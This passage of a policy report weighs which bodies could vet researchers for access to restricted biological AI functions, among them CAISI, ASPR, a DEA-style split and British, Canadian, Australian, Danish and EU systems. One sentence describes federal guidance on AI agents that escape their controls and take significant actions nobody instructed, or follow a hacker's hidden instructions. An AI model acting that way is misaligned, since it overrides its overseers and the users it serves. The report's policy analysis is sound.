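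The order is less clear about who sets the threshold. The three departments must develop the test and determine the threshold, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult officials from the White House, CISA and, where appropriate, the Department of War. The phrase could mean the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. In any case, NIST does not decide, though the departments consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

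Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under a clause in Section 3, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. The clause does not stop Congress from creating a licence, and it does not mention users. But an agency could not use the order to make OpenAI limit a model to vetted scientists, since this would probably be a condition on distributing the model.

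The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary review periods and trusted partner tier could become requirements in practice. The administration has also acted more forcefully, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The order does not define "trusted partner". Its only guidance is that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as an example. An organisation left off the list has no published criteria to meet and cannot appeal under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

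In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that without public criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. She also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

For the first problem, she proposes that NIST publish function-based criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. For the second, she wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

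The proposal for criteria is the stronger of the two for biology. Classified tests of a model may need to stay secret, since they could reveal what an attacker should look for. The host has much less reason to hide the basic conditions a laboratory must meet. Honest applicants need to know these conditions to prepare for them and to show when an official has misapplied them. Publishing them would also show dishonest applicants which documents to forge, but the companies already publish many of their conditions, and the host could keep its fraud checks confidential.

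### What biology would need

A version of the order for biology would have to differ in most of its main parts.

| Part of the system | Cyber, under the order | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Advanced cyber capabilities | Help with growing, altering or designing dangerous organisms and toxins |
| Who judges the model | The NSA director | Officials with biological expertise, probably with CAISSI's help |
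| Who gets access | Organisations that could help protect critical infrastructure | Laboratories, and named people within them |
| How long vetting matters | Mainly before general release | As long as a provider restricts the functions |
| What a refused applicant can do | Nothing, under the order | Ask for reasons and appeal |

The president could make most of these changes by amending the order, as long as developers took part voluntarily. Anthropic's partnership with the government on Mythos access suggests that an amendment may not be necessary to begin. But a private arrangement like this gives the public no more information about the criteria than the order does.

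The hardest change would be vetting individual people instead of organisations. The government might need to choose only a few dozen infrastructure companies for early access to a model, but biology has thousands of laboratories, whose students and postdocs come and go every year. Even if the government approved Duarte's university as a trusted partner, someone would still have to decide which of its staff could ask about vaccine escape.

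One bill would extend government review to biology without solving this problem. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA before release, and the review would cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA could presumably recommend that a developer limit some functions to vetted biologists, but MeriTalk's article mentions no body to vet them.

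### Writing the standard for others to apply

CAISI could write the vetting standard and leave the applications to another body. This smaller role would suit its history much better. Kratsios told Congress in January that the center should "focus on what NIST is really good at", meaning standards.

The center did similar work in October, when it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies' definition of an incident covers an agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take, but not one that follows a hacker's hidden instructions. A vetting standard would need to define terms such as "legitimate purpose" and "affiliated researcher" just as carefully.

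In Duarte's case, a standard could settle many questions that each company now answers for itself. It could specify which documents prove her identity, who at the university confirms her job and which record checks she needs for each function. It could require an influenza specialist from another institution to read her plan. It could also set an end date for her approval, give providers a deadline for reporting suspicious use, and guarantee her written reasons and a new reviewer if she is refused. If OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted the standard, one approval could work for both.

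The center could contribute most by matching functions to checks. Carter and Butchello's framework leaves a gap here, which CAISI could fill by testing tools, publishing examples for each risk level and revising them as models improve. A health agency or a university network would struggle to do this alone.

FedRAMP, the federal system for approving cloud computing services, is a precedent for dividing the work. Independent assessors check services against security controls written by NIST, and government agencies decide whether to use the services. Liu's proposal follows the same pattern. A discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June would go further by having the center certify outside organisations to audit the largest AI developers and report back to it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The center could likewise certify vetting bodies and withdraw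 certification from any that approved people carelessly. However, supervising decisions on thousands of scientists would be a much larger task than auditing a handful of companies.

Providers might adopt a voluntary standard to save themselves work, and federal agencies could encourage them by buying AI only from companies that follow it. Making every provider comply would take a law.

The center would also need more advice from biologists than the House bill guarantees. The bill requires the director to consult AI developers, the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries and the intelligence agencies, among others, before publishing any standard. It does not require consulting HHS or the Department of Agriculture, which run the select agent programme. The director could add them, and it would be strange not to for a biology standard. Universities have no guaranteed say either, although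 they would do much of the checking.

Speed is another concern. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October proposal that would give NIST up to a year to publish certain AI security standards after establishing them, and would set no separate deadline for developing them. Biological AI changes too quickly for that schedule. The center could keep the rules on identity and appeals stable for years and update the list of restricted functions whenever its tests found something new.

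Even so, the smaller role would be less vulnerable to trouble at the center. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* says that the center has no permanent director and that its staff have reportedly been asked to answer informally to the White House. If CAISSI handled the applications itself and lost its staff, no one would read Duarte's renewal. If it had only written the standard, the body applying it could keep using the last published version, at least until new models made the list of restricted functions out of date.

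## Could a federal health agency run it?

A health agency could supply the biological judgment that the AI testing center lacks. The main candidate is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that leads the federal medical response to outbreaks, disasters and attacks.

### What ASPR does

ASPR grew out of failures in earlier emergency responses. During the attacks of September 11, 2001, some federal medical teams were ready to work but waited at staging areas while officials decided where to send them, according to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026). After Hurricane Katrina exposed more gaps, Congress passed the 2006 Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), which put HHS in charge of the medical side of such emergencies and created an assistant secretary to lead the work. According to ASPR's *Recognizing 20 Years of the Pandemic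 and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), the act also supported the Strategic National Stockpile of emergency medicines and BARDA, an office that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs.

The statute that defines the job (42 U.S.C. 300hh-10) makes the assistant secretary the health secretary's main adviser on medical preparedness. The one duty in it that resembles vetting is registering and credentialing medical responders before sending them to a disaster. But that involves checking qualifications, such as a nurse's licence, and a similar check would reveal little about what a virologist intends to do with an AI model. ASPR's plan for 2026–29 doesn't point towards vetting researchers either. AABB's *ASPR Releases 2026-29 Strategic Plan* (2026) summarises the plan's goals, which concern the agency's workforce, state and local resilience, emergency response, medical supply chains and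 research on emerging threats.

### An overdue law and a proposed merger

Many of PAHPA's provisions expired in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). ASPR still exists, and Congress has kept several of the lapsed provisions in effect with temporary extensions. A renewal almost passed in December 2024 as part of a large funding package. Murphy (2026) writes in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* that Congress removed the renewal after Donald Trump's transition team objected to the package's size.

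Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new renewal bill on 24 November 2026. It would support hospitals and health departments, strengthen the stockpile and speed the development of emergency medicines (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). It faces the same early-January deadline as the bill on the AI testing center. Renewal has already taken Congress more than three years, even though the law covers the nation's emergency medicines, so a vetting service that depended on it could not count on prompt renewal.

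ASPR also came close to losing its independence in 2025, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. proposed moving it into the CDC. Former officials warned in NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response* that the move could stop ASPR from doing its job, and one said the US "will get left in the dust" on disaster preparation. Several states challenged the wider HHS reorganisation in court, and a federal judge halted key parts of it, according to *Read the plan* (2026), a blog post on ASPR's strategy.

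The merger has not happened. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists ASPR separately from the CDC, with a principal deputy but no assistant secretary. John Knox held the deputy post in February 2026, and Sean Kaufman held it by October. An appeal takes months, so the official who starts hearing Duarte's could easily leave before it ends.

### Screening DNA orders and risky research

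ASPR's most relevant experience is with synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could buy parts of a dangerous virus from them. HHS issued voluntary guidance for these companies in 2010, and ASPR led a broader revision in 2023. Under the guidance, a company should compare each order with known threats, establish who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose, and contact the FBI if doubts remain.

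A provider deciding whether to let Duarte use its model faces much the same questions. But in DNA screening, the companies answer them. Writing voluntary guidance, as ASPR did, is closer to the standard-setting role proposed for the AI testing center than to running a vetting service.

Even this work has been moving away from HHS. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the White House science office the lead in helping DNA companies share data on suspicious customers, according to the Hopkins *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening mandatory and put the Commerce Department, not HHS, in charge of it. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome the bill because the US lacks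 clear, accountable oversight of biological risks.

ASPR has also helped judge individual experiments. From 2017, it led a panel that reviewed proposals for research likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. HHS funding agencies referred the proposals to the panel, which asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the scientists and their institution had shown that they could do the work safely.

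A vetting host would need to ask similar questions about Duarte's plan to predict vaccine escape. But the panel handled only a few projects in its first five years and covered only research that HHS was considering funding. It did not search anyone's police or intelligence records. A government-wide policy was due to replace the review in May 2025, but that same week President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the new policy.

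### Bills on AI and biology

Members of Congress have twice proposed giving ASPR or its parent department work on AI and biological risk, and neither proposal included vetting people.

The first was the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, introduced in both chambers in 2023. Under it, ASPR would have assessed whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or biological and chemical weapons. CongressDocket lists no action on the Senate version after it was introduced and referred to committee on 19 July 2023, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

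The second is the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act* (2025), from Senators Ted Budd and Ed Markey. It would give HHS 180 days to write a strategy against threats such as AI-designed viruses that resist treatment, and add such threats to ASPR's planning duties. According to congress.wiki, the strategy would have to assign roles and find gaps in existing systems, so it could recommend a vetting service. But no committee had marked up the bill by August 2026, according to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

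The same list includes two bills that come closer to vetting people, though neither covers AI models. One, from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, would make distributors of the most dangerous pathogens verify who their buyers are and what they intend to do. The other, the Cloud LAB Act, would require identity checks for people who run experiments remotely in automated laboratories. Neither had reached a committee markup by August.

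A provision in the Senate's 2023 bill to renew PAHPA would have had the National Academies, which advise the government on science, study AI's threat to health security. That proposal is also defunct, according to AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407*.

### A biosecurity team for HHS

The Belfer report says public health agencies train their staff to detect and respond to disease, and few of them know how to assess an adversary's intentions or use classified intelligence. That weakness would matter for vetting. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call it a structural mismatch, not incompetence. They want Congress to create a dedicated HHS biosecurity team with security clearances and funding that does not expire at the end of the year.

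The team would turn classified warnings into public health measures, give health advice in national security meetings, and compare disease data with intelligence. It would also help determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and maintain ongoing contact with the FBI and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security.

None of these tasks involves vetting researchers, and the report doesn't say the team should belong to ASPR. But such a team could make HHS a more capable host. If the FBI found an intelligence report about one of Duarte's former colleagues, a reviewer with a clearance could read it and judge whether the connection mattered. A virologist without a clearance would have to accept a summary or leave the decision to the FBI.

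The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an advisory group now based at the Atlantic Council, made AI one of its technology priorities in its July 2026 update. The update calls for stronger model testing and an exchange in which the government gives AI developers information about biological threats and gains access to their advanced models. It also warns that scientists have used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA screening misses them. That makes it riskier to rely on DNA companies to stop someone whom an AI provider should have refused. The update does not name an agency to vet users of biological AI.

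### ASPR on the six functions

ASPR could do some parts of the job much better than others.

A federal health agency has no particular advantage in verifying researchers' identities or affiliations. It also has no routine system for searching security records on outside researchers, so it would need the FBI to do that.

ASPR's main strength is judging the scientific purpose of an applicant's research. It works with vaccine developers, who understand why a researcher might study escape mutations. It could also seek advice from the National Biodefense Science Board, whose 13 members come from industry, universities, medicine and public health. The board already considers how advances in biotechnology affect national security, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026). But the board only advises, and its part-time members could not read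 thousands of applications.

ASPR's support for vaccine companies creates a conflict of interest. If BARDA were funding a rival to Duarte's vaccine, ASPR would have a stake in her competitor while deciding on her access. Outside reviewers without BARDA funding could reduce the problem, but they may be hard to find in a field as small as influenza vaccines.

ASPR would need a new system for issuing approvals, and staff who understand the providers' reports to handle withdrawals. It would also have to build an appeals process, because nobody currently applies to it for permission to do research. It already runs HHS's round-the-clock operations centre, so staff would be on duty whenever a provider such as OpenAI reported a suspicious account.

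Emergencies are the biggest problem. ASPR's *Stand Ready. Move Fast. Save Lives* (2025) describes a "steady stream" of outbreaks, natural disasters and supply problems in a single year. During a serious outbreak, the agency's leaders would rightly move people from paperwork to the response, just when influenza researchers would want urgent access to restricted models. Duarte could apply for access to help stop an epidemic, and her application could sit unread because the people qualified to approve it were busy with the response.

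Congress could reduce this risk by forbidding ASPR from reassigning the vetting staff in an emergency, or by giving the work to an HHS office with no emergency duties. Such an office already reviews scientists' applications under a much older programme.

### How scientists get permission to study Schedule I drugs

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs by their medical value and risk of abuse. The strictest category, Schedule I, includes heroin and LSD, which the law treats as having a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Scientists may still study them if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department.

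The law splits the decision. The DEA checks the applicant and the security of the drugs, while HHS judges whether the scientist is qualified and the research worthwhile. In practice, staff at HHS's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do the scientific review. Under the DEA's long-standing regulations, the standard process works like this:

1. The scientist sends the DEA an application and a research protocol, which covers her qualifications, the purpose and methods of the study, the amount of the drug she needs and how she will store it.
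2. The DEA forwards them to HHS within seven days.
3. HHS has 21 days to assess her and the protocol, or 30 for a clinical study. It consults the DEA on how to keep the drug from being stolen or sold.
4. If HHS approves, the DEA has ten days to register her or begin the process of refusing her.
5. If the DEA proposes to refuse, it must explain why, and she can ask for a hearing and later go to court.

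Once HHS has approved a scientist, the DEA can reject them only on grounds in the statute, such as a false statement on the application, a drug felony or the loss of a state licence. Disliking the study is not enough, but HHS cannot make the DEA ignore a conviction.

The deadlines for a non-clinical study add up to 38 days, but Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told a House committee in 2020 that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. An incomplete protocol goes back to the applicant, who may also need state permission and an inspection of her storage. Going beyond the approved protocol can require another review.

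Congress created a faster route in the HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The route covers research that HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs conducts or funds, and drug studies that the FDA has allowed to proceed. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can start such a project 30 days after notifying the DEA. If the scientist has no registration, the DEA has 45 days to grant one or begin refusal proceedings. The act also made it easier for colleagues to work under one registration and for a scientist to use several nearby sites.

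### The same split for biological AI

A version for biological AI could give the security check to the FBI and the scientific review to HHS. The FBI would probably just report its findings, as it does in the select agent programme, and HHS would handle the approvals.

| Stage | Schedule I drugs | Biological AI |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Scientist sends the DEA a form and protocol | University sends one form and a research plan |
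| Scientific review | HHS judges the scientist and the protocol | HHS judges the scientist and whether she needs the restricted functions |
| Security check | DEA checks the applicant and the storage | FBI searches its records for listed grounds to refuse |
| Approval | DEA issues a registration | HHS tells every participating provider what she may use |
| Monitoring | DEA inspects records and drug supplies | Providers report suspicious use to HHS |
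| Refusal | Reasons, a hearing and access to the courts | The same |

Duarte's university would confirm her job and submit her plan. An influenza specialist would read the plan while the FBI searched its records. If neither check found a problem, OpenAI and Anthropic would receive the same approval. Any problem the FBI found would have to fit one of the grounds in the law, and she could contest it. Neither provider would need to see her police file.

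The research plan would have to be less specific than a drug protocol. A drug study uses a known substance at a set dose, but a scientist's questions to a model change as results come in. If Duarte needed a new review whenever she asked about another mutation, she would soon go back to a weaker model. HHS could instead approve a purpose and a set of functions, and require another review only if she moved to a different pathogen or wanted more dangerous capabilities.

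Monitoring would be harder to copy. A DEA inspector can compare a laboratory's records with the drugs in its safe, but a single AI company might see only part of a suspicious pattern. DNA screening has a similar problem, because someone could split a dangerous order among several companies. Hopkins proposes that an independent body collect reports of suspicious orders in a database that the companies could not access directly. A vetting service could do the same with reports about AI users, so that Anthropic would not learn what Duarte had asked OpenAI.

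The HALT Fentanyl Act's shortcuts would suit some cases better than others. A researcher with a valid approval could gain access to a new version of the same model 30 days after giving notice, unless HHS objected. Automatic access would be a mistake for first-time applicants, because a slow FBI check might mean the bureau had found something that needed investigation. HHS could also reuse a funder's scientific review, such as one by the National Institutes of Health, but that review might focus on the project's scientific merit. Someone would still have to assess whether the project needed the restricted functions and how an attacker could use the results.

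The drug programme also shows why a deadline is not enough. HHS would need enough reviewers to meet it, and biological AI could bring in many more applicants than the small field of Schedule I research. It would help if the reviewers worked in an office like the FDA's, where they could keep reviewing applications while ASPR responded to an emergency such as a hurricane.

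## What could allied governments build on?

Britain, Canada and Australia already check people who work with dangerous pathogens. Denmark licenses the organisations that hold them, and the European Union regulates the companies behind the most powerful AI models. None of these systems covers a scientist who only wants to use an AI model, but a vetting host could borrow parts of them. An American agency would also need to understand them before it relied on a foreign government's assessment of a researcher.

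Of three British bodies that are easy to confuse, only the Home Office vets people. It works with the police to control access to certain pathogens. The AI Security Institute tests models, and the new AI Biosecurity Lab will use them.

### Britain's model testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does much the same work as CAISSI. When the technology secretary changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in 2025, he told the UK Parliament that it focused on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Developers let it test their models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

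The institute has more money than its American counterpart. Reid (2026) calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models, and reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that it will receive another £120 million. It could probably afford a vetting office, but it has no authority to run one. It would need legal access to police and security records, staff to read research plans, an independent body to hear appeals, and a law or contracts to make providers follow its decisions.

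UK ministers have considered a law on testing AI models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation. Such a law would oblige developers to hand over models for testing but would not address who may use them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Narayan announced further AI security plans in October, but that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in them.

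In an older paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues proposed a more modest role for the institute. They recommended that it regularly assess the risks of biological design tools by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts, because they did not think testing the tools directly was practical yet. They also wanted it to study safeguards, including ones that reserve some capabilities for some users. This work would help a vetting host decide which functions should require a check on the user. CAISI could provide the same help in the US.

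### A laboratory that will be a customer

The UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. It is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to a government text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the lab will be an independent non-profit and will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, along with trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind "will look to provide"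 trusted access too.

So the lab will receive trusted access, but the text gives it no role in deciding who else does. Its own staff will presumably have to pass the companies' checks.

It could still look like a natural host because it plans to hire people who understand both AI and biology, and it will work closely with Britain's health security and defence science agencies without belonging to a ministry. But two-thirds of its announced resources could come from the two companies whose customers it would vet, largely as credits for their products. Like ASPR, it might also have a stake in an applicant's competitor.

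To vet people, the lab would need a law that let it obtain the results of police and security checks, and funding that did not depend on the providers. It would be better suited to reviewing research plans for a public host. The government has promised the lab a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and non-profits. A similar panel could read applications if members stepped aside when they had a stake in the result.

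### Britain's pathogen law

Part 7 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* covers a list of pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use, including pandemic strains of influenza. Owen Pryce, a fictional British colleague of Duarte's, works on one of these strains at a university in Wales.

The university must notify the Home Office before his laboratory can keep the virus. The Home Office passes the details to the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, and a local police adviser then contacts the laboratory to make sure its security is adequate, according to ProtectUK's *Notifying your intention to hold pathogens and toxins* (2021).

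A police inspector can then require the university to list the name, date of birth, address and nationality of everyone with access to the virus. The university has a month to comply, and from then on it must keep out anyone not on the list. It can propose new people, but they have to wait 30 days unless the chief of police lets them start sooner. The police may check the names against lists of people with known links to terrorist organisations, according to the University of Glasgow's *Biological Security for Pathogens and Toxins*.

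Pryce neither applies for clearance nor receives it. If the 30 days pass without an objection, he can start work. This is cheap and spares most scientists any paperwork, but it gives Pryce no proof of vetting to show anyone else. The lack of an objection could mean that the police searched their files and found nothing, or that they never searched them.

A secretary of state (in practice the home secretary) can also sign a direction that names Pryce and orders the university to keep him away from the virus, the laboratory or the whole site, if she believes this is necessary for national security. Unlike the US select agent rules, the Act has no fixed list of disqualifying convictions. An old conviction would not bar Pryce automatically, but he also could not tell in advance what would bar him.

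He could appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission. The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, appoints its members under Schedule 6 to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. The commission applies the principles of judicial review. Broadly, it asks whether the home secretary acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, so it cannot lift the ban merely because it would have made a different decision. Either side can seek permission to appeal to a higher court on a point of law.

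*The Pathogens Access Appeal Commission (Procedure) Rules 2002*, in their original version, give Pryce six months to appeal. If the government objects to showing him some of its evidence, one of its law officers can appoint a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for Pryce in hearings closed to him. Once the advocate has the material, the two can no longer discuss the case, though the advocate may ask the commission for permission to seek information from Pryce. Pryce gets a summary of what he missed only if the commission can produce one without harming national security or another public interest.

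The commission can overrule the government's objection to disclosure. Even then, the home secretary may keep the material secret by no longer relying on it.

A vetting law for AI could copy the special advocate system for refusals that rest on intelligence. Using an advocate to correct a mistake about someone's name would be expensive, and a second official could usually correct it in an afternoon. The commission hears only appeals against a home secretary's direction, so Pryce could not use it to challenge OpenAI.

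Extending this system to AI would take another act of Parliament. Ministers can change the list of pathogens and toxins if both Houses agree, and they can extend the controls to toxic chemicals, animal and plant pathogens, and pests. The list also covers physical DNA and RNA from the listed organisms. None of this covers an AI model. The duties also fall on whoever occupies a building, but Pryce could use a model at home.

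Parliament could put similar duties on providers instead. OpenAI would send the police a list of everyone in Britain with access to its restricted biology functions, and wait 30 days before adding anyone new. Someone else would still have to judge whether Pryce's project made sense.

A UK law is possible. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, the Starmer government said it would look at options for legislation, including on dual-use risks from AI-enabled biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". That government has since left office, and it had committed only to studying options. Britain's other check on researchers, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, applies only to foreigners, so it would not cover Pryce.

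### Clearances in Canada and Australia

Under Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, anyone who enters the part of a laboratory that handles certain high-risk pathogens or toxins needs a security clearance, unless someone who has one accompanies and supervises them. The Public Health Agency of Canada decides whether to grant each clearance, relying on the national police, the RCMP, for criminal records and on the Canadian Security Intelligence Service for security information.

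A clearance lasts up to five years. The agency can grant a shorter one to someone it considers a higher risk, and can suspend or revoke any clearance early. An applicant can respond in writing before a refusal and ask for reconsideration afterward. She can then ask the Federal Court to review the decision, although the court, like the British commission, mainly examines whether officials acted lawfully and reasonably.

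The Canadian system would give a foreign government much more to rely on than the British one, because it produces a dated decision. But clearance at the start may not reveal what a scientist does later. In January 2021 the agency fired two security-cleared scientists from the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. According to documents the government released in 2024, the investigation began partly because one scientist's name was discovered on a Chinese patent. The agency runs both the laboratory and the clearance system, so it has the same conflict of interest as the American departments that regulate their own laboratories.

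Australia regulates security-sensitive biological agents under the National Health Security Act 2007. Laboratories register with the federal health authorities, and people who handle Tier 1 agents, the more dangerous of two groups, need a background check. AusCheck, a federal service, coordinates the check, which covers identity and criminal history and includes a security assessment by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. Staff normally have to repeat it every two years.

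If ASIO gives a negative assessment, the scientist can generally ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review it. The tribunal can consider the substance of the assessment as well as its legality, so this appeal is stronger than Britain's. The tribunal can also hear sensitive evidence without the applicant present.

AusCheck would be the easiest part of the Australian scheme to reuse. It already runs background checks for airports and ports as well as laboratories, so its staff don't need to know virology. Parliament could add users of restricted biology models to the groups it checks, and leave scientists elsewhere to review the research plan. Canada would also need a new legal basis for clearing people, because its present clearance depends on access to a laboratory. Neither clearance shows whether the applicant needs a particular AI function, and nor does the FBI's assessment for select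 agents.

### Does Denmark license knowledge?

Denmark set up its Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness at the Statens Serum Institut, the national infectious disease institute. Under a 2008 law, companies and laboratories need a licence from the centre to hold certain biological substances, equipment for spreading them, and "related materials". The centre inspects licence holders, and each must appoint someone to take charge of biosecurity.

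The law could cover some knowledge, depending on what "related materials" means. Denmark passed it partly to carry out United Nations Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology as well as physical goods. If the Danish law uses the same definition, a licence could cover technical instructions for producing a listed pathogen or turning it into a spray.

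Denmark's licensing system would still be a poor fit for AI. Export control rules, which use the same vocabulary, usually treat technology as the specific information needed to develop, make or use a listed item. A model's advice on how influenza might escape a vaccine could help with a weapon without fitting that description. The licence also goes to an organisation for particular activities, whereas a model can answer questions about almost anything. Denmark would need to define which of a model's functions are restricted before its centre could license their use, and to check individual users.

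The centre does have the right mix of skills. Its staff look at biology and security together, and they know the few organisations that hold dangerous materials. A small country could reasonably have such a centre read research plans while the police searched their own files. That would be harder in the US, which has thousands of laboratories.

### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has power over AI providers. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

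The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk or restrict the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many providers have signed a code of practice that covers biological risks and includes limiting access to vetted users among its examples of safety measures.

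The AI Office could therefore press OpenAI to restrict a dangerous function, and OpenAI might respond by vetting users. But the office would judge OpenAI's precautions rather than individual researchers. It has no police records, no procedure for assessing a researcher and no power to issue an approval that Anthropic must accept. Under the EU's treaties, national security is each member state's sole responsibility, so Portugal would have to decide what its intelligence service could share about Duarte.

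The Act also leaves out many biological design tools, possibly including the academic tools that worry some biosecurity experts. A narrow protein model may not count as general-purpose, and the Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

The proposed EU Biotech Act, which the Commission published in December 2025, comes closer to vetting people. Broadly, companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences, check that customers have a legitimate need and report suspicious transactions. Sellers also do the checking under the American guidance on DNA orders, but the Act would make it a legal requirement.

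The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers in the US, according to the Hindustan Times. The UK Government is deciding whether to make its screening guidance compulsory, and has discussed the subject with EU officials. If governments agree on what proves that a DNA customer is legitimate, AI providers could use much of the same evidence to vet their users.

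| Country | Body | Legal basis | Who is checked | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Home Office and police | Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 | People with access to listed pathogens and toxins | Pathogens Access Appeal Commission, against a ban by name |
| UK | AI Security Institute | No law of its own | Nobody; it tests models | None |
| UK | AI Biosecurity Lab | Independent non-profit | Nobody; it will use models | None |
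| Canada | Public Health Agency | Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | People who enter high-risk areas of laboratories | Reconsideration, then the Federal Court |
| Australia | Health authorities, with AusCheck and ASIO | National Health Security Act 2007 | People who handle Tier 1 agents | Administrative Review Tribunal, against a negative security assessment |
| Denmark | Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness | Biosecurity law of 2008 | Organisations that hold listed substances or equipment | The courts |
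| EU | AI Office | AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU courts |

### Accepting another government's checks

If every country vetted AI users separately, a scientist who worked with American, British and Canadian providers might need three approvals. Mutual recognition, under which governments accept one another's checks, would avoid that. Customs agencies already do something similar for trusted traders, who get easier treatment at the border in both the US and the EU. In 2012, after comparing their requirements, the two agreed to recognise each other's trusted traders, though both kept the right to inspect any shipment.

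Suppose Britain and the US each set up a vetting host, and Pryce has a British approval when he applies to use one of OpenAI's restricted models. The American host would first need to know whether anyone had made a decision about him. A British system that worked like the 2001 Act would show only that nobody had objected within 30 days. The American host could rely on a dated approval that named him, his university and the functions he may use.

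It would also need to know which records the British had searched. If Pryce had lived in Britain all his life, British files would probably be more useful than the FBI's. But if he had spent four years at a laboratory in Boston, the British host could have missed an American arrest. The two governments could each agree to search their own records for anyone who had lived in their country, and to answer yes or no without handing over the file.

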